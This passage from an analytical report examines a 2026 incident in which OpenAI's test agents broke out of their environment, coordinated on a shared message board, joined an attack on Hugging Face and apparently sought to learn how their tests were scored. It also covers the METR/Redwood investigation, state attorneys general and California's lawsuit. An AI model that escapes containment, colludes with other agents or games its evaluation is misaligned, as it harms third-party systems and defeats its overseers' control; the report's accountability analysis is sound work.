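An experiment that OpenAI ran afterwards can support either view. The model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when it had the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. That is a large improvement from a safeguard that takes little effort to add. But the model still had the tendency without the safeguard, and even a small remaining rate can matter when there are many agents. In a hypothetical example, if half of 20,000 agents would compromise infrastructure without the safeguard, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 100 that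 would, and one success may be enough if agents can share what they find.

The break-in required both training that left the model inclined to escape and an environment too weak to contain it. Someone who thinks the training was the deeper problem can also fault OpenAI's security culture, because staff saw agents breaking the rules by communicating and let them continue. The dispute is mainly about which repair will last. Engineers can test a stronger environment directly, but it is much harder to verify that training has changed what a model will do in a new situation. A company may therefore find it easier to fund a stronger environment, whichever repair matters more.

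### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, to study the incident. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they were allowed to examine.

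| | Within the investigation | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, with most attention to 7–13 July | The earlier incidents in training; the later attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| Subject | The agents' actions, reasoning and cooperation | OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies |
| Evidence | More than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents | Checking the claims in OpenAI's own report |

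OpenAI set the period that the investigators examined. It leaves out both the point in May when a team noticed the messages and the alert that finally stopped the tests on 19 July. It includes the decisions of 27 June and 5 July, but staff made those decisions, and the investigators were studying the agents.

Within that remit, the investigators had a lot of access. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and some 700 joined the attack. They disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents wanted to find the solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. METR's conclusion suggests that hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

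METR discloses limits on its independence. It took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting.

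OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, check key findings, and suggest changes to technology, policies and procedures. CrowdStrike may therefore have looked at some of the staff's decisions, but OpenAI has not published a separate report from it. The public has only OpenAI's account of what its employees did, although there is a detailed independent account of what the agents did.

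### The attorneys general

In August 2026 a coalition of 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI. Its members said OpenAI's test had lacked "adequate safeguards or oversight", in the words of the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird said OpenAI had "so badly managed a security test" that its tool got into other networks. Alabama then issued a subpoena over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) called a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards".

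All three descriptions combine a technical failure with a governance failure. The states did not have to choose between the two, because they were addressing the whole company and could let it decide which employees would do the work.

California went further, announcing an investigation in September, serving a subpoena on 30 September and suing on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses "rogue" AI as science fiction. It says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta blamed a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California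 AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

Bonta's argument resembles Nissenbaum's warning about using the computer as a scapegoat. Describing the AI as the actor may also have legal consequences where a law depends on intent. The security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out that US hacking law concerns people who *knowingly* break into a system, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that he also thought OpenAI's first announcement was mainly publicity.

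California's claims avoid some of that difficulty. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its public nuisance law. Neither is specific to AI. The case is partly about what OpenAI told the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state alleged OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. In the Cruise case, too, the authorities punished a failure to disclose, separately from the technical fault.

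The state and the company also give different accounts of how OpenAI learned that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have found out only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In its technical report, OpenAI credits an alert from its own monitoring on 19 July and says that it told Hugging Face about the connection. Faster alerts and clearer rules might be enough if OpenAI's monitoring worked but worked late, but the monitoring needs much more work if OpenAI depended on Hugging Face to discover the problem.

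California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the nuisance and surrender any resulting profits. It also seeks $2,500 from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, for every violation of the competition law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of this size. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people misled. An order about how OpenAI runs its tests would probably change more than a $400,000 penalty would, because a judge could require a particular safeguard or approval procedure that the company could otherwise drop.

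OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone reports that he pointed to OpenAI's published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He called the problem "misaligned model activity", which makes it a research problem for the whole industry, and he offered to help develop safety standards for everyone. Bonta instead attributes the problem to avoidable decisions by one company's managers.

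No court has ruled on the claims yet, and European officials are still considering whether their law covers such tests. But the suit could produce the evidence that the August accounts lack. If OpenAI has to hand over the records of 27 June and 7 July, they may show who decided that the tests could continue, what those people knew and what they thought they were dealing with.
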